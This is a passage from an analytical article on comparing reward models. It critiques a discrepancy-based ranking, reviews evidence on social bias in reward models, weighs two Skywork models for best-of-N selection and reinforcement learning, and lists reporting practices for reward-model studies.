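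The script rescales each reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which may also distort the result. If one response gets an extremely low score, all the model's other scores end up close together. The selected pairs will then mostly be those on which the other model is very confident, and that model is more likely to be right on those. Luo and colleagues vary the number of pairs, the judge and the random sample, but those checks wouldn't reveal this problem, whereas repeating the comparison with ranks instead of rescaled scores would. Claude also provides all the labels for the main ranking, so the result partly measures agreement with Claude's preferences.

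The basic idea is still useful. Pairs on which two reward models agree don't help to decide which is better, and McNemar's test ignores them, so nobody needs to label them. A developer could run both models on 1,000 response pairs from their own application, find perhaps 120 disagreements, and have people label only those. Labelling all the disagreements, or a random sample of them, would give an unbiased estimate of the difference in accuracy, but labelling only the most extreme ones would not.

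#### Social bias

Some differences between reward models don't appear in an accuracy score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compares RewardBench scores with several social tests for 24 models. RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics, but −0.09 with the size of a model's preference for male or female pronouns. A higher RewardBench score is therefore almost useless for predicting this kind of gender bias.

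Averages can also hide bias. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored an anti-stereotypical sentence higher than a stereotypical one in 49% of all pairs, which looks neutral. But the figure was 57% for race and 36% for gender, and these opposite biases nearly cancelled out in the average.

Here too, the choice of models affects the correlations. Eleven of the 24 models are DPO models. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation with social accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.48, which is no longer statistically significant. The correlation with avoiding racial stereotypes rises from 0.56 to 0.73, but it seems to reflect differences between model families, because it disappears within individual families.

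### The verdict on the two Skywork models

For best-of-N selection, the evidence favors the newer model. It leads by 6.2 points in Factuality, the domain that best predicts best-of-N results, and this lead is more than twice its standard error even without a paired test. Liu and colleagues also compare it with version 0.2 of the older model on seven benchmarks, and it scores higher on all but the original RewardBench. A trial on new prompts would still be sensible, because those are the developers' own tests, the training data is private, and the discrepancy ranking puts the older model first and the newer one seventh.

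The 2.6-point difference is very weak evidence of which reward model will work better for reinforcement learning. Shared lineage is a reason to try the newer reward model when training a Qwen3 model and the older one when training a Gemma 2 model. For any other language model, a short training run with each reward model would be far more informative than their benchmark scores.

### What a study should report

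Most of the uncertainty in this comparison comes from information that would have been easy to publish. A study that reports reward-model scores should include:

- the benchmark's version, the number of items in each subset, and every item left out, with the reason
- the score for each subset and the formula for the average
- the chat template or judging prompt, the order of the responses, the rule for ties, and the number of missing verdicts
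- scores both with and without any style control
- the base model, the training data, and the method used to search for overlap with the benchmark
- the number of training seeds and judge runs, and whether the score is their mean or the best of them
- a paired interval for every difference that the study calls an improvement
- the score or verdict for every item, which lets readers recalculate averages and run paired tests themselves
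- for any claim about training, the language model trained, its relation to the reward model, and the source of the prompts
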